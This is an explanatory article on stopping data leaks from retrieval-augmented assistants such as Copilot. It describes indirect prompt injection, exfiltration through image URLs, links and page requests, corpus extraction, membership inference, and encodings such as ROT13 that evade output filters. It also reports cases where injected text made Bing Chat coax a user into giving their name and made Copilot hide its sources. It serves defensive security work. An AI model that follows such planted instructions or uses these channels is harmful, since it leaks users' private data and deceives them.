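# Preventing data leaks from retrieval-augmented AI assistants that cannot run code

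## How a retrieval assistant works and where data can leave it

A retrieval assistant searches a document store or the web and uses a large language model to answer from what it finds. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Organisations use it to get answers from files, emails and chats that were not in the model's training data. Some assistants can also write and run programs. Those that cannot are safer in one respect, but they still handle private text and can leak it in several ways.

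In security, egress means any route by which data leaves a system, including requests from the user's browser or another service. Exfiltration is a narrower term for deliberately transferring private data to someone not entitled to it.

For example, Ana works in a company's personnel department, and her assistant can read her mailbox and the files she shares with colleagues. Anyone outside the company can email her. An attacker might want to steal the table of everyone's salaries or the six-digit sign-in code that another system has just emailed her. The table is thousands of characters long, while the code has only a million possible values, or about 20 bits of information, so a route that can't carry the whole table may still carry the code.

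### One question, step by step

Suppose Ana asks when the new parental leave rules take effect. Before she types anything, the application has collected documents, extracted their text, split it into passages and built an index. Part of the index may be a list of keywords. The rest consists of embeddings, which a separate model makes by turning each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, Microsoft keeps an organisation-wide index of shared files and an index for each user, which can include their mailbox.

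When the question arrives, the application turns it into a vector as well and looks for the nearest passages. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and a passage's vector d:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. The search step returns the highest-scoring passages, leaving out any that Ana isn't allowed to read. Real products add other ranking signals, but similarity measures only how closely a passage resembles the question, so a stranger's email about parental leave can score as high as the department's own policy.

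The application then joins the developer's system instructions, Ana's question, the earlier conversation, the passages and any tool results into one text, called the context. Microsoft uses the term "grounding" for connecting an answer to real information in this way, and its list of grounding material includes emails, files, chats, meetings, web pages and attachments. The model generates an answer from the context. A browser or desktop program displays the answer, turning its markup into headings, links and pictures. Microsoft stores the exchange in Ana's chat history.

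By this point, a line from one spreadsheet may exist in the index, the context, the answer and the history. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) lists indexes, query logs and context assembly among the places where sensitive information can leak. Deleting or locking the original file does not by itself remove the copies.

When a question needs information from the web, Copilot writes search queries based on the user's prompt and sends them to the Bing search engine, according to Microsoft. Microsoft also says that Copilot first removes identifiers of the user and the organisation, and that it doesn't send the full prompt unless the prompt is very short. Removing the identifiers hides who is asking, but not a name or diagnosis included in the query.

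*A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) divides this pipeline into 11 modules and marks two trust boundaries. The first is where documents enter the store, since an attacker may have written them. The second is where retrieved passages enter the language model's context and can influence what it writes. The meta-model helps locate where hostile text gets in, but it helps less with where private text gets out, because none of its eight attack surfaces is specifically the display of the answer, and the catalogue built on it has acknowledged gaps around output integrity.

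### What remains when the assistant cannot run code

An assistant that cannot run code has no shell (a program for typing commands to an operating system), interpreter or scripts. Text planted by an attacker cannot make it scan a disk for files outside the search index, open its own network connection, or install a program that remains after the conversation ends. This reduces risk, and it also leaves little for a sandbox, which isolates running code, to contain.

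But the model can send data out just by writing text, because other software already has the code to do the sending. A browser loads a picture from whatever address the page gives. If the model writes a picture address with Ana's sign-in code added to the end, the browser sends her code to the server when it requests the picture.

Indirect attacks on assistants have used several such routes. Microsoft (2025) describes four:

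- **Images.** The browser requests the picture as soon as it displays the answer, so the user need not do anything.
- **Clickable links.** The data sits in the link's address and leaves when the user clicks.
- **Tool calls.** A tool that can write to a public place, such as an open code repository, can publish private text there.
- **Covert channels.** If an outsider can observe whether the assistant called a tool, then calling it or not calling it conveys one bit.

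At one bit per observation, the salary table is safe in practice. Leaking the sign-in code would take about 20 observations, which is slow but plausible.

Data can also leave through tools that only read. A search tool or a fetch tool (one that requests a web page by its address) must send a request to get text back, and whoever runs the destination sees what the request contained. Saved files and drafted messages can also leak data if someone else can open them or another program later processes them.

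Few of the ways data can leave an assistant seem to depend on running code. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, for example, is an optional setting that reduces ChatGPT's outbound requests for people who handle sensitive data. It restricts web browsing to stored copies of pages, limits the display of images, turns off the research and agent modes, stops file downloads, and prevents code written in the Canvas editor from reaching the network. Only the last of these restrictions is explicitly about what a program may do. OpenAI warns that connected apps can still be sources of private data even where they are poor routes for sending it, and that the setting does not stop hostile instructions from reaching the model.

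### Instructions from strangers

These routes matter much more because Ana is not the only person who can influence what her assistant writes. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when the text is in retrieved content instead of coming from the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. An attacker could leave text on a web page for a search to find, email it to the victim, or trick the victim into pasting it.

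Greshake and colleagues tried this on mock applications built with OpenAI models and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time. In one Bing Chat session, planted text told the model to learn the user's real name but didn't specify how to persuade the user to reveal it. The researcher playing the user mentioned being a journalist. The model chatted about work, asked about pen names and, once it had the name, offered a link containing a code derived from it. Greshake and colleagues also noted that read operations, such as searching or retrieving a page, could carry the information to the attacker. The models they tested are long obsolete, but this observation still holds because it concerns how web requests work.

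Permission checking does not prevent this, for a reason that predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a lightly altered story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user named the billing file as the destination for some debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. The compiler had used its own authority, on the user's behalf, to change a file the user had no right to touch. Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to keep the authority of one separate from that of the other.

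Ana's assistant is in the same position. It searches with Ana's permissions, and a stranger can direct its searches through an email. Every access check passes because Ana is allowed to read both the salary table and her own sign-in code.

Hardy's remedy for the compiler was to give it a separate token for each file that both named the file and granted the right to use it, so that the user's request could draw only on the user's rights. But in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that any such repair is possible inside a language model. The model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far and enforces no boundary between instructions and data. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to rely mainly on safeguards outside the model.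 One rule the article favours is that a model handling text from some party should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule, Ana's assistant could not open the salary table while it was reading a stranger's email. This would be safe, but it would also rule out many ordinary requests.

Models differ in how easily planted text misleads them. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that could only query a private knowledge base and read web pages. They hid instructions in a blog post and asked the assistant to summarise it. An attack succeeded if a secret from the knowledge base reached their server inside a page request. Success rates ranged from 72.4% for Grok 4 to zero for several models, including GPT-5 nano. The assistant had no defences beyond the model's own training, so the high rates describe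 an unprotected system. The zero rates should also be read cautiously, because the team used known attack patterns, ran each variant once, and did not revise the attacks against the models that resisted. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, identifies three conditions for this danger in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025): access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can make a system that combines all three hand over its data, as happened in a commercial product with *EchoLeak* (2025). Ana's mailbox alone meets the first two conditions. Removing the private data would defeat the assistant's purpose, and removing untrusted content would mean ignoring all mail from outside. In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, Willison considers external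 communication generally the easiest of the three to remove. That seems right for Ana, though data could leave by half a dozen routes, each needing its own control.

### Five threat models

The trifecta describes attacks that use injected instructions. Private data can also reach the wrong person without an injection, so it helps to separate cases by who attacks and where the data ends up.

| Threat model | Who attacks | Where the data ends up |
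|---|---|---|
| Accidental oversharing | Nobody | On the screen of a colleague who should not see it |
| A user who asks for too much | Someone with ordinary access to the assistant | In the answers that person receives |
| A planted document | An outsider whose text the search step retrieves | On a server or account the outsider controls |
| A link with a prepared prompt | An outsider whose link the victim opens | On a server or account the outsider controls |
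| An observer of network requests | A network operator, or the owner of a site the assistant visits | In what the observer can infer |

**Accidental oversharing** starts with a mistake in a folder's settings. For example, somebody saves the salary table on a site that the whole company can open, and it does no harm for two years because nobody knows it is there. Then a colleague in sales asks the assistant what account managers earn, and the assistant can find the table. Indexing a file makes people more likely to come across it, even though, as Microsoft notes, it does not change who has permission to read it. Microsoft's documentation also explains how to keep sites with payroll or personnel data out of the index.

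**A user can deliberately ask for too much.** Suppose Ana's department also runs a question-answering assistant for all staff, and the assistant can read the salary table. A curious employee could try to piece together the table through a series of harmless-looking questions. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) defines leakage over a whole sequence of exchanges, so checking each answer separately can miss it. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) classifies attackers by whether they can inspect the system's internals or see only its answers, and by whether they already know something about the documents. An employee who has seen last year's salary table would belong to the group that sees only answers but has some prior knowledge.

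**A planted document** can reach Ana's open mailbox as an email from an outsider. When Ana later asks an ordinary question, the search step returns a passage from that email. She doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, so this is a zero-click attack if the data then leaves through, say, an image. Filtering the search results by Ana's permissions does not help, for the reason Hardy's compiler illustrates.

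**A link with a prepared prompt** can start a conversation with some assistants, because they accept an opening question as part of their web page's address. If Ana follows such a link from an outsider while signed in, the assistant receives the outsider's words in place of her own question. The attack requires her to click, but it gets around any defence that treats only retrieved passages as suspect. The pasted-text trick that Greshake and colleagues described in 2023 worked on the same principle.

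**An observer of network requests** may never interact with the assistant. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), the observer is an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the local network who watches encrypted traffic between a user and a model. McDonald and Bar Or inferred the topic of prompts from packet sizes and timing across 28 models, often with near-perfect accuracy. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) extends this kind of observation to groups of cooperating agents.

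Assistants that browse from the user's own machine expose more. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on assistants that visited 70 to 140 domains for each question. The attack used only the visited domains and their timing, and recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts. It assumed that the user had no VPN and that site names were visible, which is common but not universal.

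The observer can also be a website. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) placed a reference link on a page that an agent would visit. The link led to their own site, which offered the agent a choice of further pages on different subjects. The agent's choices revealed what the user had asked. With four options, each choice conveys up to two bits, and successive rounds narrowed the subject down. Over 500 questions, the reconstructed concepts had an average F1 score of 0.89, where 1 means perfectly accurate and complete. Four existing defences lowered the score by less than 0.03, because no request contained any private text for them to catch. Some of the agents tested can run code, but the attack did not use that ability.

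These observers recover the subject of a question and sometimes a profile of the person asking. They might well learn that somebody in personnel is reading up on redundancy law, but they would not get Ana's sign-in code this way.

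## Limiting which documents the assistant can retrieve

A passage that never enters the context cannot leak through an answer, an image address or a page request, so the search step is the earliest place to stop a leak. The basic control is permission filtering, which removes from the search results any passage the user is not allowed to read. Filtering is necessary because search engines rank passages by relevance, regardless of who is allowed to read them.

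*Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) tested filtering on a single store of 300 synthetic documents from finance, engineering and legal departments. Users from one department searched for another's files. Without filtering, 98% to 100% of these searches returned at least one forbidden passage. Filtering reduced this to zero and added about 19 milliseconds to each search.

### Filtering before or after the search

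An application can fetch the best matches and then drop the ones the user isn't allowed to read, or it can search only the passages the user is allowed to read.

Suppose a salesperson may read 5% of the passages in the company's store, and permissions are unrelated to relevance. If the application fetches the ten passages closest to his question and then removes those he may not read, an average of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 passages remain. In about 60% of searches (0.95 to the power of 10), none remain. To end up with ten on average, the application would have to fetch 10 × 20 = 200, where 20 is the number of all passages divided by the number he may read. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) uses the same ratio to set how far a search must widen. If the application filters first, it ranks only the passages he may read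 and returns the ten closest to his question.

Real searches don't fit the assumption exactly. People mostly ask about their own work, so they can usually read more than 5% of the top matches. But if an employee asks what managers earn, nearly all the best matches may be salary files they can't read. Filtering after the search could then leave nothing, even though a pay policy open to all staff ranks slightly lower.

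Filtering after the search loses more of the right passages as the store grows. Arceo and Narsing fetched five times as many passages as they needed, then filtered them. Recall, the share of the right passages that the search found, was perfect with 100 passages in the store but fell to 0.1 with 1,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), a study of assistants that store memories between conversations, found no such loss, but in its test only eight irrelevant items could take up places in a window of 20.

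Filtering after the search is also riskier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates it the easiest pattern to build and the weakest, because the store has already returned the forbidden passage and only a single filter keeps it from the model. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, a survey of 118 studies, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite Namboothiri's finding that systems that fetched first and filtered later exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of queries. But Arceo and Narsing's after-search filter let nothing through, and the same arrangement in the memory study put no forbidden item in any context. The 86.1% probably counts passages that reached the application before the filter ran. If so, it measures how much these systems depend on the filter, not how often the filter fails.

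Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, simulated bugs in the application's own filter and found that two of 1,000 queries (0.2%) leaked another customer's documents. None leaked when the database did the filtering. I would put little weight on the 0.2% rate because it rests on only two queries and depends on which bugs they chose to simulate.

A filtering rule in the database covers every query, including one that a programmer later adds without a filter, so the case for filtering there is stronger than this measurement suggests. Whether the filter runs in the database or elsewhere, it must be on a machine the user doesn't control, because tampered software on the user's side could skip it.

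Replacing recorded permissions with a model's judgement seems to make filtering worse. Liu and colleagues describe one AI filter that inferred what each role should see. It scored 0.89 on F1, a measure that combines missed and mistaken decisions, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

Filtering first can return too few results from a large store, which makes the answer worse but does not leak data. To avoid comparing the question with every vector, a large store links each vector to its neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the best matches. If it may follow links only to readable passages, it can run out of links before it finds enough results. *RACORN* (2026) tested one such method on stores of 1 million to 100 million vectors, requesting 100 results each time. When 1% of the store passed the filter, between 2.4% and 10.5% of searches returned too few results.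 At 0.1%, all of them did. An ordinary search that also passed through forbidden vectors kept its recall but took up to hundreds of milliseconds. Filtering first should therefore still return ten results for the colleague who can read 5% of the store, but it needs testing for someone who can read only one passage in a thousand.

### Out-of-date permissions and shared indexes

A filter needs accurate information about who may read each document. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a common design in which the indexer copies each document's permissions from SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, into the search index. If a manager restricts access to a folder at noon and the indexer next runs at midnight, the search applies the old permissions for twelve hours.

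Most people also get their rights through groups, which can contain other groups. According to *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search*, Microsoft's search service for developers looks up the user's groups when the question arrives, so removing Ana from a group should take effect sooner than changing the permissions on a file. Amazon's equivalent works out group membership, including nested groups, from data it collected earlier, according to AWS's *Document-level access controls*, so both kinds of change must wait for the next collection.

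Azure AI Search returns an error if the permission check fails, which is safer than returning a partly filtered list. However, it supports up to 1,000 permission entries for a SharePoint file and may not enforce any beyond that. Two preview versions from 2025 could also return every document if the application left out the user's identity, until Microsoft changed this in November 2025.

Deletion has a similar delay. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found that Microsoft 365 Copilot kept answering from a deleted document for about 164 seconds, and for about 183 seconds when the researchers removed the sensitive text but kept the file. Withdrawing a confidential file shared by mistake before anybody opened it would once have prevented a leak, but an assistant may already have indexed the file and can still answer from it.

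A conversation can also still contain text that the user no longer has permission to see. Arceo and Narsing warn that text from earlier exchanges stays in the context unless the application rechecks it at each turn. Some indexes only flag a vector as deleted and keep its data. Liu and colleagues cite work showing that someone with access to the stored vectors could reconstruct text from them until the operator rebuilt the index.

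An index that holds only what one group may read needs no filter, but the system must store a passage once for every group entitled to it. Han and colleagues propose copying some blocks of passages and filtering others, within a fixed storage limit. Separate indexes are easier to justify for different customers of the same software company, because their documents rarely overlap and the indexes take little extra storage. A forgotten filter also can't expose one customer's documents to another. For access within a company, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of a claims officer who may see only the claims in her queue. Its design filters during the search and again afterwards, and keeps the most restricted class of documents in a separate index. Ana's employer could keep the salary table in a separate index too.

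### Files that were always readable

These controls enforce the permissions an organisation has set, so they don't prevent accidental oversharing, such as a salary table saved on a site open to the whole company. Office365ITPros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025) describes the same problem with Delve, an earlier Microsoft app that was good at surfacing sensitive documents. It attributes the problem to careless permissions, usually at the level of a whole site, and says Copilot is even better than Delve at finding such files.

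The lasting fix is to correct the permissions, but Microsoft also offers ways to hide content while that work goes on. An early one, Restricted SharePoint Search, limited organisation-wide search to an allow-list of up to 100 sites. Copilot could still use sites the user visited often, files shared directly with the user, and the user's own emails and chats. Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026) sets the end date at 31 January 2027 and says the company will not transfer the settings to a newer control. If an organisation does nothing, its hidden sites may become searchable again the next day.

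With the replacement, Restricted Content Discovery, administrators instead pick the sites to hide, and the rest stay searchable. It changes no permissions, so anyone who could open a file before still can. According to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*, the setting does not cover OneDrive, where employees keep their own files, and on a site with more than 500,000 items it can take over a week to reach Copilot. It also exempted files the user had recently worked with, but Microsoft (2026) announced that it would remove this exception in late July. Microsoft cautions that hiding too much makes Copilot's answers inaccurate or incomplete.

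A sensitivity label is a tag on a single file or email, such as "Confidential", and a data-loss-prevention (DLP) rule can stop Copilot from reading any item with that label. Microsoft explains that the item can still appear in an answer's citations, so a title like "Redundancies, March" could reveal sensitive information by itself. The rules do not protect a salary table that nobody has labelled, and they do not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025. Changes can take four hours to apply. The rules originally covered only files in SharePoint and OneDrive, but Microsoft announced in *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) that from mid-April they would cover Office files stored anywhere, including on the user's own computer.

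On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential despite a DLP rule against it. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) cites Microsoft's service advisory of 3 February, which attributed the failure to a coding error that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seemed unaffected, though TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that a sent thread presumably includes the messages it replies to. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

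The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an entry in its register of AI incidents, says the fault led to privacy breaches. That may be too strong, because sent mail and drafts belong to the person asking, who could already read them, so the fault did not by itself show them to anyone new. But it did put text the organisation had decided to exclude into the assistant's context, where an injected instruction could have reached it.

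A simple test would have caught the error. The Office365ITPros author ran it after the fix had arrived, sending a labelled email about a fictitious project and then asking Copilot about it. Copilot acknowledged the email but declined to disclose its content. Any organisation that relies on such a rule could repeat the test for each mail folder after every major update.

### Why permission filtering does not stop planted instructions

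Permissions, hidden sites and labels determine what Ana's assistant can read. They have no effect on whose instructions it follows.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues demonstrated this in a fictional company, where a junior saleswoman shared a false sales report with her director. The report alone had little effect, because Copilot presented it alongside the genuine one, with links to both. When the false report also told the model to disregard other documents, Copilot gave only the false figures. A further instruction made it omit the link to the source. The saleswoman needed no permissions on the director's other files. The first kind of attack took between 74 seconds and nearly seven minutes to affect the answers, depending on the number of documents involved. Copilot has changed since 2024, and these planted instructions corrupted answers without sending data to an outsider, but an attack that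 stole data would pass the same permission checks.

Ana's assistant is exposed in the same way, because she is allowed to read both the stranger's email and her own sign-in code. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) concludes more generally that checking a user's identity before retrieval is not enough, because permission rules do little to control what a model writes once it has the text.

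Arceo and Narsing tried 90 injection prompts against their filtered store, and none obtained a forbidden passage. In these tests, the attacker was the user, who wanted another department's files, and the database filtered results by the user's identity, whatever the prompt contained. The result doesn't show that filtering stops injection through a planted email, where the user is innocent and is allowed to see the data the attacker wants.

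Filtering does limit the damage from an injected instruction, because the assistant can retrieve only documents the victim is allowed to read. An attack on a new starter therefore exposes less than an attack on Ana. Restricting access to overshared folders helps protect against both curious colleagues and outsiders who take over a colleague's assistant.

### Searching less than the user may read

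The retrieval scope is the set of documents the search may use for a given user and question. To protect Ana further, her employer has to make this set smaller than the set of documents she has permission to access.

Some emails can be excluded with almost no loss to the user. Ana never needs her assistant to quote a sign-in code, so the indexer can skip automated security emails. Excluding all email from external senders would block the easiest route for an outside attacker, but the assistant could no longer tell Ana what a job applicant wrote or whether the pension provider had replied. Some attacks would still get through, because colleagues forward outside messages and paste them into documents, and because attackers can be employees, as in *ConfusedPilot*.

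A less drastic option is to search trusted and untrusted sources separately. Each question could draw on internal files or on outside mail and web pages, but not both. This relaxes David C's rule that a model handling a stranger's text should have only the stranger's privileges. The stranger's email could still mislead the assistant, but the salary table would not be in the same context. The separation must cover the whole conversation, since passages retrieved for Ana's first question remain in the context when she asks her second. Her mailbox must also be divided, because it holds both the stranger's message and her private mail.

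Copilot already has a limited form of source separation. Microsoft offers a DLP rule, in preview, that makes Copilot skip web search when a prompt contains sensitive information such as a passport number, and answer from internal sources where it can. The rule checks only the text the user types, not uploaded files. The organisation must also define the kinds of information to look for, which is easier for card numbers than for remarks about someone's health.

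The application can also limit retrieval to the sources a task needs. To answer Ana's question about parental leave, the assistant needs the policy site, not her mailbox. The application should set this limit from her question, or from a menu where she picks "policies" or "mail", before the model reads any retrieved text. If the model can widen the limit later, an instruction planted in a retrieved document could cause it to do so.

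Guessing the scope from a question is unreliable, though. Liu and colleagues report that the recall of one company's confidentiality filters fell to 74.35% when users left out the name of the project they were asking about. Having Ana pick the scope from a menu avoids the guess, but it gives her more to do, and she may choose wrongly.

Narrow scopes can also exclude much useful material. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* compared checking permissions across all stored memories with confining the search to separate sessions. With the permission check alone, recall of the evidence the user was entitled to see was 0.233 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither arrangement placed a forbidden item in the context, so the narrower scope lowered recall with no measured gain in protection against users who request data they aren't allowed to see. Any benefit would have to come from keeping planted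 text away from private data, which the experiment did not test.

Separating the sources would make little difference to many of Ana's questions, because the answers seldom need to combine policies, payroll and outside correspondence. But if an applicant emails to ask for a particular salary and Ana wants to know how it compares with the team's pay, the assistant needs the email and the salary table in the same conversation. With the sources separated, she would have to look up each in its own conversation and compare the figures herself.

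## Leaks in the answer itself, and filters on the text

Sometimes the attacker is the user, who reads the leaked data in the assistant's answer. Permission filtering is the first remedy, but it doesn't suit an assistant meant to answer from documents its users aren't allowed to open. Suppose the all-staff assistant in Ana's company draws on 5,000 past enquiries to the personnel department, each with the department's reply. Staff are allowed to benefit from these past cases, but not to read a colleague's enquiry about debt or sick leave. Permission filtering would leave the assistant with nothing to answer from. Suppose also that the application strips links and images from the assistant's answers, so data can leak only through the words.

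### Copying a document store by asking questions

An attacker who wants to copy a document store through its assistant needs questions that retrieve new passages and make the model repeat them. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, sent 250 such prompts to each of two test systems. One held 200,000 medical dialogues and the other held 500,000 emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers. For 115 of the medical prompts and 116 of the email prompts, the answer included at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words) copied from a stored document. When the prompts asked about particular diseases, 183 of 250 did so.

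Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, attacked 25 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT whose makers had uploaded their own files. All 25 leaked stored text within two queries. With 100 questions, the team recovered 41.73% of a 77,000-word book and 3.22% of a Wikipedia collection of 1,569,000 words. The collection still leaked more text, roughly 50,000 words compared with 32,000 from the book. The book was also an easier target, because the attacker knew what it was about and the model had probably seen it in training.

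Developers have since trained models to refuse such requests. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the older attacks on a store of 1,000 medical dialogues, with the model instructed not to disclose stored text. They recovered nothing from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o mini. The paper also tested an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence and revised until it works. After about 300 questions, this attack had recovered 34.0% of the documents from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 45.7% from GPT-4o mini, 48.1% from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 49.4% from DeepSeek-V3. A document counted only if the recovered text was nearly identical to the original.

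Newer models have replaced all four and may resist attacks better. The contrast between old and adaptive attacks probably matters more than the exact rates, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have looked safe in a test with last year's prompts.

### Testing whether a document is in the store

An attacker may only want to know whether a particular document is in the store, which is called membership inference. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) points out that learning that a patient's record or a contract is there can itself reveal confidential information. In Ana's company, a manager might suspect that somebody on the team has asked how to report harassment. Confirming that the enquiry exists would do harm even if the manager never read it.

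In one method, the Interrogation Attack, the attacker prepares 30 questions that a candidate document would answer, puts them to the assistant, and counts the correct replies. A high score suggests that the search step is finding the document. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* attributes this signal to the assistant's usefulness, since retrieval improves answers about material in the store.

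The signal can be weak. In *Private-RAG*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the 30-question attack on a store of about 200,000 medical dialogues, using the small model Mistral-7B, and it reached an AUC of about 0.6. AUC is the chance that a stored document scores higher than one that isn't stored, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Other attacks require less from the attacker. The attack in *Five Queries Are Enough* uses five questions. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026) gave the attacker only a paraphrase of the target text, and their attacks still beat three earlier ones in many cases. An ensemble defence, which combines the results of several prompts, substantially reduced the leakage from one of their two attacks.

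An attacker needs a candidate document to test, so membership inference can't reveal one that nobody suspected. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists versions for privacy audits, which Ana's department could use to check whether its own assistant gives away particular enquiries. *E-MIA* (2026) notes that membership inference can work even when the system discloses no text word for word, so a filter may have nothing to block in any answer.

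### Refusing the question

The simplest control is a system instruction not to repeat stored text. In the 2024 tests by Qi, Zhang and colleagues, such an instruction reduced the share of text recovered on a small Llama 3 model from 88.88% to 87.57%. Later models followed similar instructions when facing the older attacks, but not when facing the adaptive one. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, He and colleagues tried four wordings. After 100 questions, their attack had recovered between 28.5% and 31.3% of the store, compared with 28.6% without any instruction.

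The application can also have a second model read each question and reject it before the search begins. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks under four defences. Five of the attacks openly told the model to copy its sources, and the screening model rejected most of their questions. The sixth, called IKEA, asked questions an ordinary user might ask and collected what the answers revealed, and screening did not stop it. The answers IKEA collected were paraphrases, so it recovered less of the sources' exact wording, but a paraphrase can still reveal private information, such as a colleague's debts.

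Stricter screening hinders honest users. He et al. tested DataSentinel, a model trained to detect prompt injection. It caught the attack prompts written for two of the four target models and missed those for the other two. It also flagged 96.1% of a collection of complex but harmless prompts.

### Matching the text of the answer

Other controls inspect the answer after the model has written it. Data-loss prevention usually relies on pattern matching. A program searches the answer for anything shaped like a card number, a national insurance number or an email address, and masks it or blocks the answer. If the organisation has a list of known secrets, the program can search for those exact strings too. This is fast but, like Copilot's rule for web searches, it detects card numbers more reliably than remarks about somebody's debts. Six-digit sign-in codes are also hard to detect because they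 look like invoice numbers.

Pattern matching also depends on the secret being written in the expected way. Rahman and Kim (2026) measured how much this matters in *The Framing Gap*. In their tests, instructions planted in a web page told GPT-4o to put a secret token, written in various ways, into an outgoing request. The attack came from the page rather than the user, but the filter still had to recognise a known secret in text. They ran 20 trials for each form of the token and tried two filters, one that looked for the token itself and one that first undid the five encodings its designers had anticipated.

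| How the model had to write the token | Leaks with no filter | Leaks with literal matching | Leaks with the decoding filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hexadecimal | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| With hyphens | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| With spaces | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| ROT13, a letter substitution | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Literal matching stopped every unencoded leak and no others, so the average over the first six rows fell only from 56.7% to 50.0%. The decoding filter reduced that average to zero. Rahman and Kim then tried three encodings it had not been built to undo. ROT13 leaked every time, while a Caesar shift and base32 never did, for an average of 33.3%. Those two didn't leak without the filter either, because GPT-4o couldn't write base32 correctly and didn't follow the instruction to use the Caesar shift, although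 it could produce one. A more capable model can presumably write more encodings, so a filter will have to decode more of them.

An overlap limit compares the answer with the passages the search step returned, so it needs no list of secrets. One measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. Another compares their embeddings. If the score passes a threshold, the application withholds the answer. He et al. set the threshold at 0.6 for both measures and had the model space out the letters of its answers. Neither check flagged any answers, and the share of the store recovered after 100 questions fell by at most three percentage points.

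Translation should defeat ROUGE-L just as easily, since a French version of an English enquiry shares few words with it. An embedding model trained on several languages might still detect the similarity. But a good answer is also similar in meaning to its sources, so Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* that such similarity cannot separate proper use of a passage from leakage. A limit strict enough to catch paraphrases would also block many of the answers Ana's colleagues need.

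The application could instead rewrite the passages before the model sees them, so that the model has no original wording to copy. When He and colleagues had another model rephrase each passage, their attack's recovery rate against GPT-4o mini fell from 45.5% to 36.7%. The recovered text was still very close in meaning to the originals, scoring 0.974 on a scale where 1 is identical. Summarising the passages reduced near-exact recovery to zero, but similarity in meaning was still 0.911, and the assistant became much less useful. A judging model chose its answers over the normal ones in only 19.6% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

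Zeng and colleagues found in 2024 that summarising roughly halved the leakage from general requests but did little against specific ones. Their summariser kept whatever was relevant to the question, so it would keep a colleague's phone number if somebody asked for it.

### A second model as judge

A judge model takes the question and the draft answer as input, perhaps with the retrieved passages, and classifies whether the answer discloses too much. Unlike a pattern or an overlap score, it can detect a paraphrased secret, and probably a translated one.

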